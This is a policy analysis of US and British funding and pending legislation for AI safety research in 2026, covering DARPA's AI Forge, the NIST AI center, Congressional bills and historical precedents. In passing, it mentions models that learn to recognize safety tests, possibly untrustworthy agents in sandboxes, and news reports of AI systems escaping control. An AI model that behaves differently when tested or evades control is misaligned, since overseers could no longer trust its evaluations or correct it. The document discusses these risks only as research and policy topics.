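The next program, AI Forge, began with one sentence in America's AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025. It recommended that DARPA lead a program on interpretability, control and robustness against attack, together with NSF and the federal AI center at NIST. The plan was not binding and provided no money. DARPA, NSF and the center still held a workshop in January 2026 with eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 military and intelligence agencies, and they announced the program that June.

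DARPA's *AI Forge* sets out 15 research challenges, five in each area. Several are close to what alignment researchers already study. One is to develop methods for finding which mechanisms inside a model cause a decision and predicting how those mechanisms will behave under stress. Another is to build sandboxes, restricted environments for AI agents, on the assumption that the agent inside may not be trustworthy. A third is to design tests that still predict a system's behavior when it has learned to recognize tests.

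A few of the 15 challenges are less clearly risk research. One is about judging the results of AI systems that do scientific research, which would be useful even if AI were harmless. Another is about protecting systems that keep learning in the field, and DARPA holds that the military benefits of such learning outweigh its risks. Still, at least 10 would probably pass a strict test for risk research, a much higher share than in NSF's first round.

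| | Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | AI Forge |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | NSF and a foundation | White House plan |
| Size of an award | Up to $800,000 or $1.5 million | Up to $1.5 million in the first cycle |
| Length | Up to three or four years | 12 months |
| Defense against attackers | Out of scope | One of three main areas |
| Topics | Fixed for both rounds | Revised every six months |

In 2023, NSF's definition of safety did not include defense against attackers, which makes up a third of the 2026 agenda. If Congress asked agencies to add up federal spending on safety research, the total would depend heavily on which definition they used.

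DARPA justifies the program by arguing that companies neglect these problems because solving them has no immediate commercial payoff. That is probably true of some military needs, such as keeping an agent from leaking information between classification levels. It is less convincing for interpretability and control in general, because AI companies have their own reasons to understand their products and already publish research in both areas. DARPA also ran a program on explainable AI from 2017 to 2021. The case that the program adds research is strongest for the university work, since few professors can otherwise get this kind of help from the companies.

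Nearly 130 universities answered DARPA's request for information, and GovSignals' *About AI Forge* listed 129 participating institutions in late August 2026. The list includes 12 of the 15 institutions in NSF's first round, among them Harvard, Berkeley and the University of Michigan. Princeton, another of the 15, is absent, as is Stanford. The responses show that many universities want the money, but responding takes little effort and doesn't show that any university has changed the direction of its research.

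Funding had not yet started. The same page showed no active projects in late August, 13 months after the Action Plan. DARPA expects to make several awards a year, each worth $750,000 to $3 million or more. Ten awards a year at the first cycle's cap of $1.5 million would total $15 million, or 7 percent of the rough $210 million estimate for the field.

The rules favor established teams. Each university may submit only one proposal per cycle, so administrators have some say over which group applies. The lead scientist must be a citizen or permanent resident and must spend at least a fifth of their time on the project. Graduate students can work on it, but every foreign participant needs approval before the team presents its proposal.

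### The federal AI center

The center that helps run AI Forge has been renamed twice since the Biden administration founded it in 2023 as the U.S. AI Safety Institute, inside NIST. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill* describes the change as a sign that the Trump administration was moving away from AI safety and toward rapid growth. By November 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

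The center's work has changed less than its name. Lutnick's order shifted its focus toward national security and foreign models, but testing remained central. The 2027 budget request would fund the center to test commercial systems for cybersecurity, chemical and biological threats. The administration dislikes the word "safety" but still wants much of the research, which it now describes as security work.

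Congress provided the center with up to $10 million for 2026. IFP puts the total available that year at $15 million by adding half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. It estimates that the center would need $84 million a year to do everything the Action Plan assigns to it, and $26 million for a minimal version. IFP favors a larger center, so its estimate may be too high, but it calculated the figure from staff numbers and compared it with Britain's equivalent.

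Even the larger budget would pay for little outside research. IFP's cost estimate sets aside 10 percent of staff and overhead costs for grants and contracts, or roughly $7 million a year. The center contributes to the field mainly through its own tests and the information it gets from companies, so publication is especially important. However, the center has stopped publishing. ABC News reports that Congress began asking in August 2026 why the reports on AI systems had ended.

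The same report describes staff who informally answer to a White House office, a director hired and fired within days in April, and a successor who resigned after a few months. The head of NIST is also the center's acting director. Because the center lacks ARPA-E's legal protections, the executive branch can rename, redirect or neglect it without Congress's approval. A House committee has voted to establish the center in law.

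The center may get more money, but at the expense of other measurement research. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) describes a request to raise the center's budget from $11 million to $28 million in 2027. The same request would cut NIST's laboratory programs as a whole by $115 million, or 14 percent, and the House committee's version would cut them by about as much. Some of the scientists who would lose funding develop the measurement methods that AI testing relies on.

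### Britain's programs

Britain has spent more, through two bodies. Its AI Security Institute has a budget about eight times the American center's. Like the center, it began as a safety institute in 2023 and has no statute establishing it. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project with £15 million from a coalition of governments, companies and philanthropists. The project offered researchers grants of up to £1 million, and Amazon added cloud computing worth up to £5 million. By February 2026 the fund had grown to about £27 million, partly with money from OpenAI, and the institute had chosen 60 projects in eight countries.

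A researcher who studies a company's products with its money may hesitate to embarrass the company if they hope for another grant. But companies can provide computing and technical advice that a government can't easily buy.

The other body is the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which Parliament created in 2022 and modeled partly on DARPA. The law that created it does not specify a research subject. One of the agency's first program directors, David Dalrymple, chose AI safety, and ARIA committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI, a program to develop mathematical guarantees about what an AI system will do. That is roughly five times the federal contribution to NSF's program. The law bars ministers from dissolving the agency in its first ten years.

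ARIA shows that a law can support a subject without naming it. The agency is protected and free to choose what it funds, and it produced a larger safety program than the 2020 American act, which mentioned safety but left agencies to decide what that meant. But ARIA's choice depended on hiring one person with a strong interest in the field, and a different director might have chosen something else. Both British programs are too new to show whether their grants changed what scientists study.

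### Computing power, access and speed

Most of the evidence on whether funding steers research comes from medicine and energy. AI safety differs from those fields in some ways that raise the estimated effect and in others that lower it.

Changing subject is probably less expensive in machine learning than in biomedicine. Myers found that even small changes are expensive in biomedicine, partly because laboratories depend on specialized equipment. Someone who studies image classifiers can start on language models with much the same software and mathematics, as Li's group did. A call for safety research should therefore attract more machine learning researchers per dollar than an NIH call attracts biologists, at least among those whose work is already close to the topic.

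Money alone may accomplish less, however, because some of the research needs things that grants don't cover. NSF's smaller awards came to at most $267,000 a year, less than IFP's cost for a single technical employee. That can support a professor and a few students but can't pay for training a large model. Nor does a grant entitle a scientist to examine a company's unreleased model. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsored the bill on shared computing, told the House committee that advanced research might end up "behind closed doors" at large companies, according to Roll Call. Kelley (2026) reports in *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure* that NSF launched a center in September 2026 to widen access to computing.

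AI Forge tries to solve both problems by promising universities computing power and access to the companies' models. In its first cycle, the program provides them through the cloud, and applicants leave cloud costs out of their main budget. If that works, it could attract people whom a larger cash grant would not. But the promise depends on what the companies agree to share.

Researchers without access to the most capable systems can still do useful work. They can study the internals of published models, and in one of its challenges DARPA asks for methods that explain a model's failures without access to its internals. But findings from a smaller public model may not hold for the most capable systems, and only someone with access to both can check.

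Federal grant programs also adapt more slowly than companies, which can change their research priorities within months. AI systems change almost as fast. NSF wrote its call in early 2023, and the longest grants from its first round could run until about 2027. DARPA, by contrast, plans to revise its challenges every six months. A five-year authorization that listed specific technical problems would be out of date before the first grants ended.

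The broad questions have lasted longer. The 2023 call was for ways to inspect a model's internal logic, detect unexpected behavior after release, and back claims of safety with rigorous evidence. All three reappear in the 2026 challenges, now applied to AI agents. So a law that described the subject this broadly could probably stay relevant for five years.

Training people fits this pace less well. AI Forge can pay a student's stipend, but its awards last 12 months, much less time than a doctorate takes. A professor who takes on a student with that money has to find most of the remaining funding elsewhere, and companies can hire the student away before they finish their thesis. That may still help safety if the student joins a company's safety team, but it would leave universities with fewer people to check the companies' work.

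## What research provisions now before Congress would do

As of December 2026, several bills in Congress would order research on AI safety more directly than any existing law does. Two of them are almost entirely about such research. The *Reliable Artificial Intelligence Research Act of 2025*, by Senators Maggie Hassan and Jim Banks, would have the Department of Homeland Security run prize competitions in interpretability and in robustness against attack. Representative Kevin Kiley's *Ensuring Safe and Ethical AI Development Through SAFE AI Research Grants* (2025) would have the National Academy of Sciences, a private body that advises the government, set up a grant program.

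Other bills include safety as part of a broader program. The *AI Grand Challenges Act of 2026* would create AI prizes at NSF. The CREATE AI Act, which the House science committee rewrote in an *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 2385* (2026), would make NSF's shared computing pilot permanent. The Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* and the House's AI Security and Innovation Act would both put the federal AI center at NIST into law. The committee also rewrote the latter, in an *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026).

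| Bill | Subject and agency | Sum authorized | Definition of safety research | Reporting | Expiry | Latest action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable AI Research Act (S. 3336) | Prizes for interpretability and robustness; Homeland Security | $10 million in total, 2026–30 | Defines both terms | One report by the department | Funding ends in 2030 | In committee since December 2025 |
| Safe-AI grants (H.R. 6402) | Grants for "safe AI"; National Academy of Sciences | None | None | Proposal within a year | None | In committee since December 2025 |
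| AI Grand Challenges Act (S. 3809, H.R. 7434) | Prizes in 16 categories; NSF | None | None | On each prize and every two years | None | In committee since February 2026 |
| Future of AI Innovation Act (S. 3952) | Voluntary testing standards and test facilities; NIST and Energy | None for the center or test facilities | None for the center or test facilities | Yearly, plus a review after three years | Test facilities end after seven years | In committee since February 2026 |
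| CREATE AI Act (H.R. 2385, S. 4441) | Shared computing; NSF | None | None | Yearly, by the operator | None | House committee approved it in June 2026 |
| AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363) | Testing AI for security risks; NIST | $20 million a year, 2027–32 | Lists security threats | Yearly, to two committees | Five years after enactment | House committee approved it in June 2026 |

Only two of the bills have passed a committee. The House Science Committee's *Full Committee Markup* reports that members approved both by 29 votes to 0. In early September, LegiScan's *US HB2385* showed no action on the CREATE AI Act after that vote. The same committee approved earlier versions of both bills in 2024, as Tech Policy Press' *Nine AI Bills Pass US House Science, Space and Technology Committee* reported, and neither became law. Bills that haven't become law when this Congress ends on January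 3, 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

These provisions also face plenty of competition, with dozens of AI bills in the two chambers (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*).

### How much new money

Four of the six bills specify no dollar amount. The Reliable AI Research Act authorizes $10 million over five fiscal years, the first of which has already ended. That is $2 million a year for at least two competitions, or about 1 percent of the rough $210 million estimate for technical AI safety research in 2025. Because of a drafting error, the bill authorizes the money to carry out "this section," meaning the funding section itself, rather than the sections that create the competitions. Committee staff could easily fix this, but the committee has not taken up the bill.

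Under Kiley's bill, the Academy would propose a budget and an appropriation within a year of enactment. Appropriators would then have to act on it, so the first grants would probably come two or three years after the law is enacted. NSF took less time than that to write its 2023 safety call and make awards.

The AI Grand Challenges Act would set minimum prizes but provide no money for them. Each winner would receive at least $1 million, or at least $10 million in the cancer competition, the only one the bill requires. Safety shares the last of the bill's 16 categories with subjects such as privacy and the origin of digital content. If NSF divided its prize money evenly among the categories, that whole category would get about 6 percent.

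The bill lets NSF accept money from companies, foundations and other agencies. This could be its most useful provision for safety research, since a foundation could offer to pay for an interpretability prize, much as Open Philanthropy helped pay for NSF's 2023 safety grants.

The CREATE AI Act also does not specify a funding amount. NSF would establish the permanent program only if its director judged the pilot a success. The bill requires a free tier of access, but the amount of free computing would depend on appropriations, and none of it is reserved for safety research. Academics who study safety might still benefit more than those in other areas of AI, because they often need to run large models and rarely have the money to do so.

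The AI Security and Innovation Act authorizes $20 million a year for the federal AI center, twice the maximum that Congress provided for 2026. But that is less than the administration has requested for 2027 and less than IFP's minimal version of the center would cost. The bill could therefore give opponents of the President's request a procedural argument under House rules.

Representative Jay Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, called its funding level "insufficient" (Roll Call), and offered but then withdrew an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year. Brian Babin, the committee's chairman, said in his *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup* that the right figure might be higher than the amendments proposed, but he also wanted to avoid endangering the bill. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios had told Obernolte in January that the center could use more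 resources (FedScoop, 2026).

With this much support, the center would probably get a larger budget even without the bill. Financially, the bill would mainly make the budget harder to cut later, and a low authorized figure weakens that protection.

### Who would enter

Two larger packages also include prizes. The *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026), by Representatives Ted Lieu and Obernolte, combines prizes, shared computing and the federal center with provisions on subjects such as whistleblowers and deepfakes. *The Great American AI Act*, a draft by Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan from June 2026, has the same three research components. It ties these fairly uncontroversial provisions to one of the most disputed questions in AI policy, whether federal law should override state AI laws. The draft would override many of them for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan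 AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

Unlike a grant, which funds a plan, a prize pays for a result. This makes relabeling harder in one respect, since a team has to submit a working method and can't win by describing its usual research in the words of the call. Prizes also help outsiders, because judges, unlike grant panels, can score an entry without asking whether the team has published on the subject.

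The drawback of prizes is that entrants pay for the research themselves and most of them lose. In Myers's model, a prize offers a payoff without reducing the cost of entry. A professor without spare money or computing may not be able to compete with an AI company whose interpretability team is already at work. The Reliable AI Research Act does not stop a company from entering research it finished before the competition opened, so a prize could reward good work without prompting any.

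The department could avoid most of this problem through the rules it writes. The bill allows competitions in several phases, with a different pool of contestants for each. An early phase could pay small sums for promising ideas from teams that have never published on interpretability, and a later one could test the resulting methods on models that no entrant has seen. Of the six bills, this one comes closest to a call aimed at outsiders, but the phases are optional. The bill also requires the department to consult NSF and NIST, which know the research community better than it does.

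The AI Grand Challenges Act would require individual winners to be citizens or permanent residents, even if they enter as part of a group, so foreign graduate students could not share in a prize.

A separate bill, the Workforce for AI Trust Act (H.R. 9334), would direct NSF to support fellowships and training for people who will build, evaluate and govern trustworthy AI. The House science committee approved it 35 to 0, and members added support for independent testing of AI systems. Funding newcomers may be more promising than offering prizes, provided that NSF pays for whole doctorates. But the agency could spend the money on any of the dozen aspects of trustworthy AI in the 2020 law.

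### Definitions and checks

The Reliable AI Research Act has the best definitions of the six. It defines interpretability as how accurately people can understand how a model makes decisions and how its outputs respond to changes in its inputs, so a model that only gave more correct answers would not qualify. The robustness competition is for "capable" models that resist attack in at least one high-risk use, which is loose enough that a company could enter the next version of a commercial product.

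No bill in the table, including this one, has a rule like NSF's 2023 rule against projects that improve safety mainly by improving ordinary performance, though Congress could add one in a single sentence.

Kiley's bill comes closest to naming alignment, because its statement of policy calls for AI development that ensures "consonance with human values." But it never defines "safe AI." After consulting industry, government and academics and taking public comments, the Academy would write principles to guide the grants. That process could produce a good definition, though companies would have a strong interest in a broad one.

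The bills to establish the federal center have moved away from the word "safety" in their official titles. The title of the House Science Committee's *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024) referred to evaluating the "robustness, resilience, and safety" of AI systems. The title of its successor, the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), as introduced, refers only to evaluating AI systems. The center's duties, which matter more than the title, cover seven kinds of security failure, including theft of a model and prompts that get around its safeguards, as well as tests for chemical, biological and nuclear threats. They include little on models that pursue goals their developers did not intend.

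The committee partly filled this gap with two amendments. One added research on explainability and interpretability, and the other directed the center to assess trends in AI systems that do AI research on their own. Both subjects matter to people who worry about losing control of AI, yet both amendments passed by voice vote, so the word "safety" seems to be more controversial than the research.

None of the six bills provides a proper outside check. The Department of Homeland Security would evaluate its own competitions. The Senate's center bill requires a review of its test facilities after three years, but the agencies that run the facilities would conduct the review. They would measure whether the program encouraged collaboration and the use of AI, not whether the tests found anything dangerous. The House committee ordered a GAO study in the same June session, but it was about liquid cooling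 for data centers.

The House's center bill would also let the director decide whether to publish evaluations, and it would require a company's consent before the center could release information the company provided. Some confidentiality is necessary because companies take part voluntarily. But the bill would not require the center to resume the reports it stopped publishing in 2026. The annual report would cover the budget, goals and foreign competition, and would not have to list projects.

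The center would have less institutional protection than ARPA-E has. The bill would let it hire up to 15 experts outside the usual pay rules and give its director a place in White House discussions of AI policy. But the center would not get a separate budget request, and the law creating it would expire after five years, before its funding authorization ends.

### The defense acts

The annual defense act is probably the best way to pass any of these provisions, because Congress passes one every year. The 2020 AI law passed as part of one. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, count nearly two dozen AI provisions in the act for fiscal year 2026, which is already law. One provides for an AI research institute. Another requires the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on advanced AI, including artificial general intelligence (systems that match people across most intellectual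 tasks).

The deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff chair the steering committee. The committee must forecast how the technology will develop, propose policies for evaluating it and limiting its risks, and report to Congress by January 31, 2027. It must meet at least once every three months, and it ends on December 31, 2027. The act gives it no dedicated staff or budget. Basumallik and colleagues found no public sign by the end of June 2026 that the Pentagon had set up the committee, although the deadline was April 1.

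The committee's plan could be useful even without money, as early coordination was for the quantum initiative. But the quantum agencies wanted the work, and it isn't clear that the Pentagon wants this committee. Banks, a sponsor of the interpretability prizes, asked the defense secretary in March for a briefing on the committee. Basumallik and colleagues think sustained interest from even one member of Congress could improve its chances.

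Other sections cover the military's own use of AI. The Pentagon has until June 2027 to write a standard method for assessing its AI models and until January 2028 to assess the major ones. The definition of a major system excludes systems with fewer than 500 users a year and those used only for research, so it could miss the most advanced ones. The method might eventually help outside researchers, but only if the Pentagon shares it.

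By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defense act for fiscal year 2027, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). Basumallik and colleagues highlight AI provisions on autonomous weapons, procurement and the capabilities of adversaries, but none on AI safety research. Negotiators often add other bills to the final text, so the center or the prizes could still be included.

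### A worked estimate

Suppose Congress authorizes $100 million for AI safety research and appropriates half of it. If half of that money pays for additional research, and 80 percent of the additional research is on topic, the law produces $20 million of new safety research:

$100 million × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = $20 million

The record of earlier programs suggests a lower figure. The middle values are 0.7 for the share appropriated, 0.15 for the additional share (from the nanotechnology Act) and 0.65 for the share on topic (from GAO's audits of NSF's risk research):

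$100 million × 0.7 × 0.15 × 0.65 = $6.8 million

The next table changes one factor at a time and keeps the other two at their middle values.

| Factor | Middle value | Range | New safety research ($ millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share appropriated | 0.7 | 0.5 to 0.9 | 4.9 to 8.8 |
| Share that is additional | 0.15 | 0 to 0.6 | 0 to 27.3 |
| Share on topic | 0.65 | 0.1 to 1 | 1.1 to 10.5 |

The low end of the range for the share on topic comes from Maynard's strict grading of NSF's nanotechnology projects, and the high end comes from NSF's 2023 safety grants, judged by the agency's own definition. The high end of the range for the additional share is a judgment based on firearm-injury research, where most of the money Congress provided for 2020 was probably additional.

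The additional share matters most, and would still have the widest effect if its true maximum were 0.3, about half the figure in the table. It is also the hardest to measure, and AI safety could fall at either end of the range. Federal spending on the subject is small, which makes it resemble firearm research. But companies and philanthropists already pay for much of the work, and DARPA plans to fund similar topics through AI Forge. A law that only put AI Forge into statute would closely resemble the nanotechnology Act.

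A program's design could therefore matter more than the size of its appropriation. If a call for proposals aimed at outsiders raised the additional share to 0.4, and a strict definition with outside checks raised the share on topic to 0.9, the same $100 million would produce about $25 million of new safety research. Raising only the share appropriated, from 0.7 to 0.9, would add $2 million to the middle estimate.

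The two bills that name a sum appear to have small effects by this method. The Homeland Security prizes are a new program that the department didn't request, so it is generous to assume that half the money would be appropriated. If 90 percent of that went to on-topic work, an assumption based on the bill's definitions, the $10 million would produce between $0.7 million and $2.7 million of new research over five years, depending on whether the additional share is 15 or 60 percent. That is roughly one to three grants of the size NSF made in 2023. For the federal center, 70 percent of $20 million is $14 million a year, only $4 million more than its maximum for 2026. The money would mostly pay for the center's own staff.

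A set-aside could do more without new authorization. If Congress reserved 5 percent of NSF's AI spending for safety research, the agency would have about $32 million a year for it, 16 times the annual value of the Homeland Security prizes. The genome project's ethics program received the same share of that project's budget. The money would come out of other AI research, and without a separate competition NSF could meet the quota by counting existing grants.

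## Whether research laws prepare or delay regulation

Bills that fund AI safety research don't require AI companies to change what they do. Supporters of research-directive laws think research should come before regulation, because regulators need measurements, test methods and trained staff. A research law can supply these for a small fraction of what a rule costs the economy. It can also pass when a rule can't, so the realistic alternative to a research law may be no law.

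Critics think research laws can delay regulation because they pass easily. Legislators can vote for research, tell voters they acted, and avoid a fight with industry. Opponents of a rule can then cite the unfinished research as a reason to wait. Scientists who depend on the grants also have little incentive to say they already know enough to support a rule.

The behavior of regulation's opponents gives some support to both views. The National Rifle Association campaigned against the CDC's firearm research, probably because it expected the findings to help the case for gun control. If research only postponed rules, the association should have welcomed it. But many opponents of climate rules voted for climate research, which fits the view that research delays regulation.

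### Acid rain

Coal-burning power plants release sulfur dioxide, which turns into acid in the air and can fall as rain or snow hundreds of miles away. The Acid Precipitation Act of 1980 ordered a ten-year federal study, the National Acid Precipitation Assessment Program (NAPAP), which cost a little over half a billion dollars. The program's former research director, J. Laurence Kulp, expected pollution controls to cost "tens of billions of dollars," so the study cost at most a few percent as much as the controls he expected.

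NAPAP found limited damage. About 4 percent of lakes in the regions it surveyed were acidic, with high concentrations of these lakes in places such as the Adirondack Mountains. Acid rain harmed red spruce at high elevations, but the program found no general forest decline and no measurable crop loss. Sulfur pollution also caused much of the haze in the eastern states.

Congress then passed a strong rule, Title IV of the 1990 Clean Air Act amendments. It required annual sulfur dioxide emissions to be cut by 10 million tons from 1980 levels, mostly from power plants, which could trade emission allowances. According to NAPAP (2011), the research that it and others did in the 1980s "culminated in" this rule.

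Politics probably did more than NAPAP's research to bring about the acid rain controls of 1990. President George H. W. Bush proposed the controls in 1989 and signed the law in November 1990, but NAPAP published its final assessment in 1991. Congress had interim findings and drafts, and these were milder than many advocates' claims. Kulp's article *Acid Rain*, written during the debate, called the proposed cuts a "crash effort". Ronald Reagan, who had preferred more research to controls, left office in January 1989. That month, George Mitchell of Maine, a state that received the pollution, replaced Robert Byrd of West Virginia, a coal state, as Senate majority leader.

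The research most clearly influenced how the rule worked. The law calculates many of the allowances using each plant's 1985 emission rate, which it defines as the figure in NAPAP's emissions inventory. Without a plant-by-plant inventory, Congress would have struggled to divide the allowances.

The program did less well on the question legislators most needed to answer, whether controls were worth the cost. *Benefit-cost implications of acid rain controls*, an evaluation from Carnegie Mellon University, praises the program's scientific contributions but finds key gaps in its work on the costs and benefits most relevant to policy. The gaps were large. *The Costs and Benefits of Reducing Acid Rain* (Burtraw, Krupnick and colleagues, 1998) used a model developed for NAPAP and found that the benefits of the rule would substantially exceed its costs. Most of the benefits would come from fewer early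 deaths, because people would breathe less sulfate. Lakes and forests, the main concerns of the 1980s, would contribute relatively little.

This result also strengthens the critics' case. If the controls were worth several times their cost, ten years of waiting cost far more than the research. But the research law caused that loss only if Congress would have passed a rule earlier without it. Congress probably wouldn't have, because Reagan was president and Byrd led the Senate Democrats.

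Research continued after the rule passed, since the 1990 amendments renewed the program. The *National Acid Precipitation Assessment Program Report to Congress* explains that Congress asked the program to assess the costs, benefits and effectiveness of Title IV. This assignment was more useful than the original one because the scientists now had a specific policy to evaluate.

### Climate change

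The President signed the Global Change Research Act one day after signing the acid rain controls. The act set up a permanent research program across federal agencies and required a scientific assessment at least every four years, but it did not limit emissions.

Both parties supported the act. By AEI's account, Democrats hoped the program would lead to political action on climate, while Republicans saw it as a substitute for other action. Agency scientists expected more funding, and the White House budget office wanted better control over fast-growing science budgets. So the act's wide support did not mean that its backers agreed on what should come next.

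Roger Pielke, a political scientist, covers the act's passage through Congress in *Policy history of the US Global Change Research Program* (2000). He and Daniel Sarewitz made the critics' argument in *Wanted*, an essay in *Issues in Science and Technology*. They argued that politicians in the late 1980s avoided a bitter fight by accepting that science could settle uncertainties about the future, which removed the need to act in the present. In their words, "research itself served as action". They also questioned whether a program to reduce uncertainty would bring a decision any closer, since policymakers often decide under uncertainty.

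The program struggled to do even what the act required. The act promised "usable information" for policymakers, and in 1994 the White House replaced the committee in charge, partly because it had not provided any. More than two decades after the act passed, *Towards Useable Science* still described the program as struggling with this part of its mandate. The National Academies' *Advancing the Science of Climate Change* (2010) concluded that an effective program needs the involvement of senior officials in the White House budget and science offices. The assessments also came late. The program had published five by 2023, when a four-year schedule called for eight, and in 2007 a federal court ordered the government to produce one.

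Defenders of the act can reply that its assessments eventually supported regulation. In *Massachusetts v. EPA*, a 2007 Supreme Court case on greenhouse gases from cars, the Environmental Protection Agency cited research laws as a reason not to regulate, as critics had feared. It argued that Congress had chosen research over limits on emissions. The Court rejected the argument by five votes to four and held that research and regulation complement each other. In 2009 the agency formally found that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare, relying heavily on assessments by the federal program and other scientific bodies. A federal appeals court upheld that finding in 2012.

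The finding was only a first step, yet it came 19 years after the act. The research law was probably not the main reason for the delay. According to the American Institute of Physics, opposition to greenhouse gas rules became obligatory for Republican politicians in the early 21st century, and they blocked legislation. Such opposition would very likely have existed without a research program. The assessments are politically vulnerable too. In 2025 the Trump administration proposed to rescind the 2009 finding and dismissed the scientists who were writing the next assessment.

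The assessments influenced rules because the Clean Air Act already required the agency to regulate pollutants it found dangerous. Once the evidence was strong enough, opponents of a rule had to defend inaction in court. No comparable federal law covers advanced AI, so even convincing evidence of its dangers would not oblige any agency to act unless Congress passed a new law.

### What the AI bills need from research

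Three proposals from 2026 would provide that missing authority. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to oversee the evaluation of advanced models, with power to block dangerous ones (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). The proposals differ in who would do the testing and what a company would have to prove.

The SAFE AI Act, a draft by Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models against federal safety standards before the companies used them, even internally. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a license before release and rely on independent organizations for testing. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would also use independent organizations but set no binding federal safety standards. The details of FRONTIER below come from the version introduced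 in July, which Trahan has since revised.

Parts of these bills could work immediately, while others need methods that researchers have not yet developed:

| Provision | Bill | What it needs | Is the method ready? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report serious incidents within 72 hours | FRONTIER | Company records and an office to receive reports | Yes |
| Audit whether a company follows its own safety plan | FRONTIER | Access to staff and documents | Mostly |
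| Limit inputs to AI development, such as computing power | SAFE | Records of what a company uses | Mostly |
| Pass safety tests before release | SAFE, MONITOR | Tests that predict behavior in real use | Only in part |
| Limit the growth of capabilities | SAFE | An agreed scale of capability | No |
| Keep meaningful human oversight of AI research | SAFE | A way to measure how much people check | No |
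| Show that benefits outweigh catastrophic risk | FRONTIER | The probability of rare disasters | No |

The safety tests are only partly ready for use in regulation because models can learn to recognize them. This is one of the problems AI Forge is meant to address. The acid rain rule was easier to enforce because instruments could measure sulfur dioxide at the smokestack.

The last row is the hardest. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) calls a company's precautions acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of the probability and size of each. One way to write that is:

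expected benefits > Σ (probability of disaster i × harm from disaster i)

Suppose a model would bring $10 billion in benefits and its only danger is a disaster that would cost $1 trillion. The model passes if the probability of the disaster is below 1 percent. To apply the standard, a reviewer must be able to tell 0.3 percent from 3 percent. Nobody has a reliable way to do that for a kind of disaster that has never happened, so two honest reviewers could reach opposite verdicts on the same model.

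FRONTIER leaves this problem to the reviewers. To get a license, an organization must propose its own benchmarks and methods and explain how it will keep them up to date. It loses the license if new technology makes its methods obsolete, or if models it approved turn out to be unsafe and it had not warned of the defect. The Foundation for American Innovation prefers this to fixing detailed technical standards in law, and thinks private specialists have more capacity than the government. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, said in a statement published by Capitol Releases that AI "is hard to measure" and changes faster than any law. But the company under review hires the reviewer, which gives reviewers a reason to develop cheap and lenient methods as well as good ones. Publicly funded research would give the regulator an independent basis for judging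 those methods.

Regulation can also help research. There is little demand for methods of detecting deception when testing is voluntary, but a licensing law would give every reviewer a reason to want one. It would also make companies share information that research grants can't obtain, since FRONTIER entitles reviewers to unredacted records and access to a company's systems. Some of what reviewers learned could guide public research, though confidentiality rules would limit how much they could publish.

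Timing is a problem even if Congress funds research and passes rules at the same time. Most of SAFE's requirements would take effect 18 months after enactment. AI Forge started slowly and makes year-long awards, so its first projects will finish at least 25 months after the White House proposed it. A research program that started alongside SAFE and moved at the same speed would finish its first projects at least seven months after the rules took effect. This is a good argument for funding the research now, but a weaker one for delaying the rules, because the incident reports and audits don't depend on the research.

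### Staff and money

A regulator also needs staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines OpenAI's plan for reviewing models before release, and points out that such reviews can constrain companies only as far as the federal AI center has the staff and tools to keep up. The same is true of SAFE, which would have the government do the testing. The institute adds that with only about five leading companies, government testing might be faster and more independent than a private testing industry built from scratch.

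Congress has put the center's funding and the oversight rules in separate bills. The June draft that preceded FRONTIER would have authorized $100 million a year for the center from 2027 to 2029, FedScoop reported. In July the sponsors introduced only the draft's oversight provisions, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. The separate bill for the center would authorize only a fifth as much. Either bill could pass without the other, which would leave the regulator with too few testers or the testers without power to stop a release.

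Another bill, from Representatives George Whitesides and Pat Harrigan, would prepare for regulation by having the center measure how well AI systems can do AI research on their own and ask companies how much of that work people review. Whitesides's office presents the bill as a response to a July statement in which more than 1,300 AI company employees asked the government to support developing tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. SAFE's limits on capability growth would require the same measurements. If both bills became law, Whitesides's would serve much as NAPAP's emissions inventory did, though companies could withhold data because their testing agreements with the center are voluntary.

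### Competition for time

Research bills use little of Congress's time because few members oppose them. But the end of a session is crowded, and *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September. *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) found lawmakers busy with other matters while reports of AI systems escaping control multiplied. SAFE's sponsors released its text on December 2, a month before this Congress ends, and it has almost no chance of passing before then. A research bill passed in December would therefore not displace it.

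The larger risk is that members of Congress who have just voted for an AI safety bill will feel less pressure to support a stricter one later. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that a draft bill Anthropic circulated to lawmakers could forestall stronger rules. That draft would regulate companies weakly rather than fund research, but a research law could have the same effect if its sponsors presented it as Congress's answer to AI risk.

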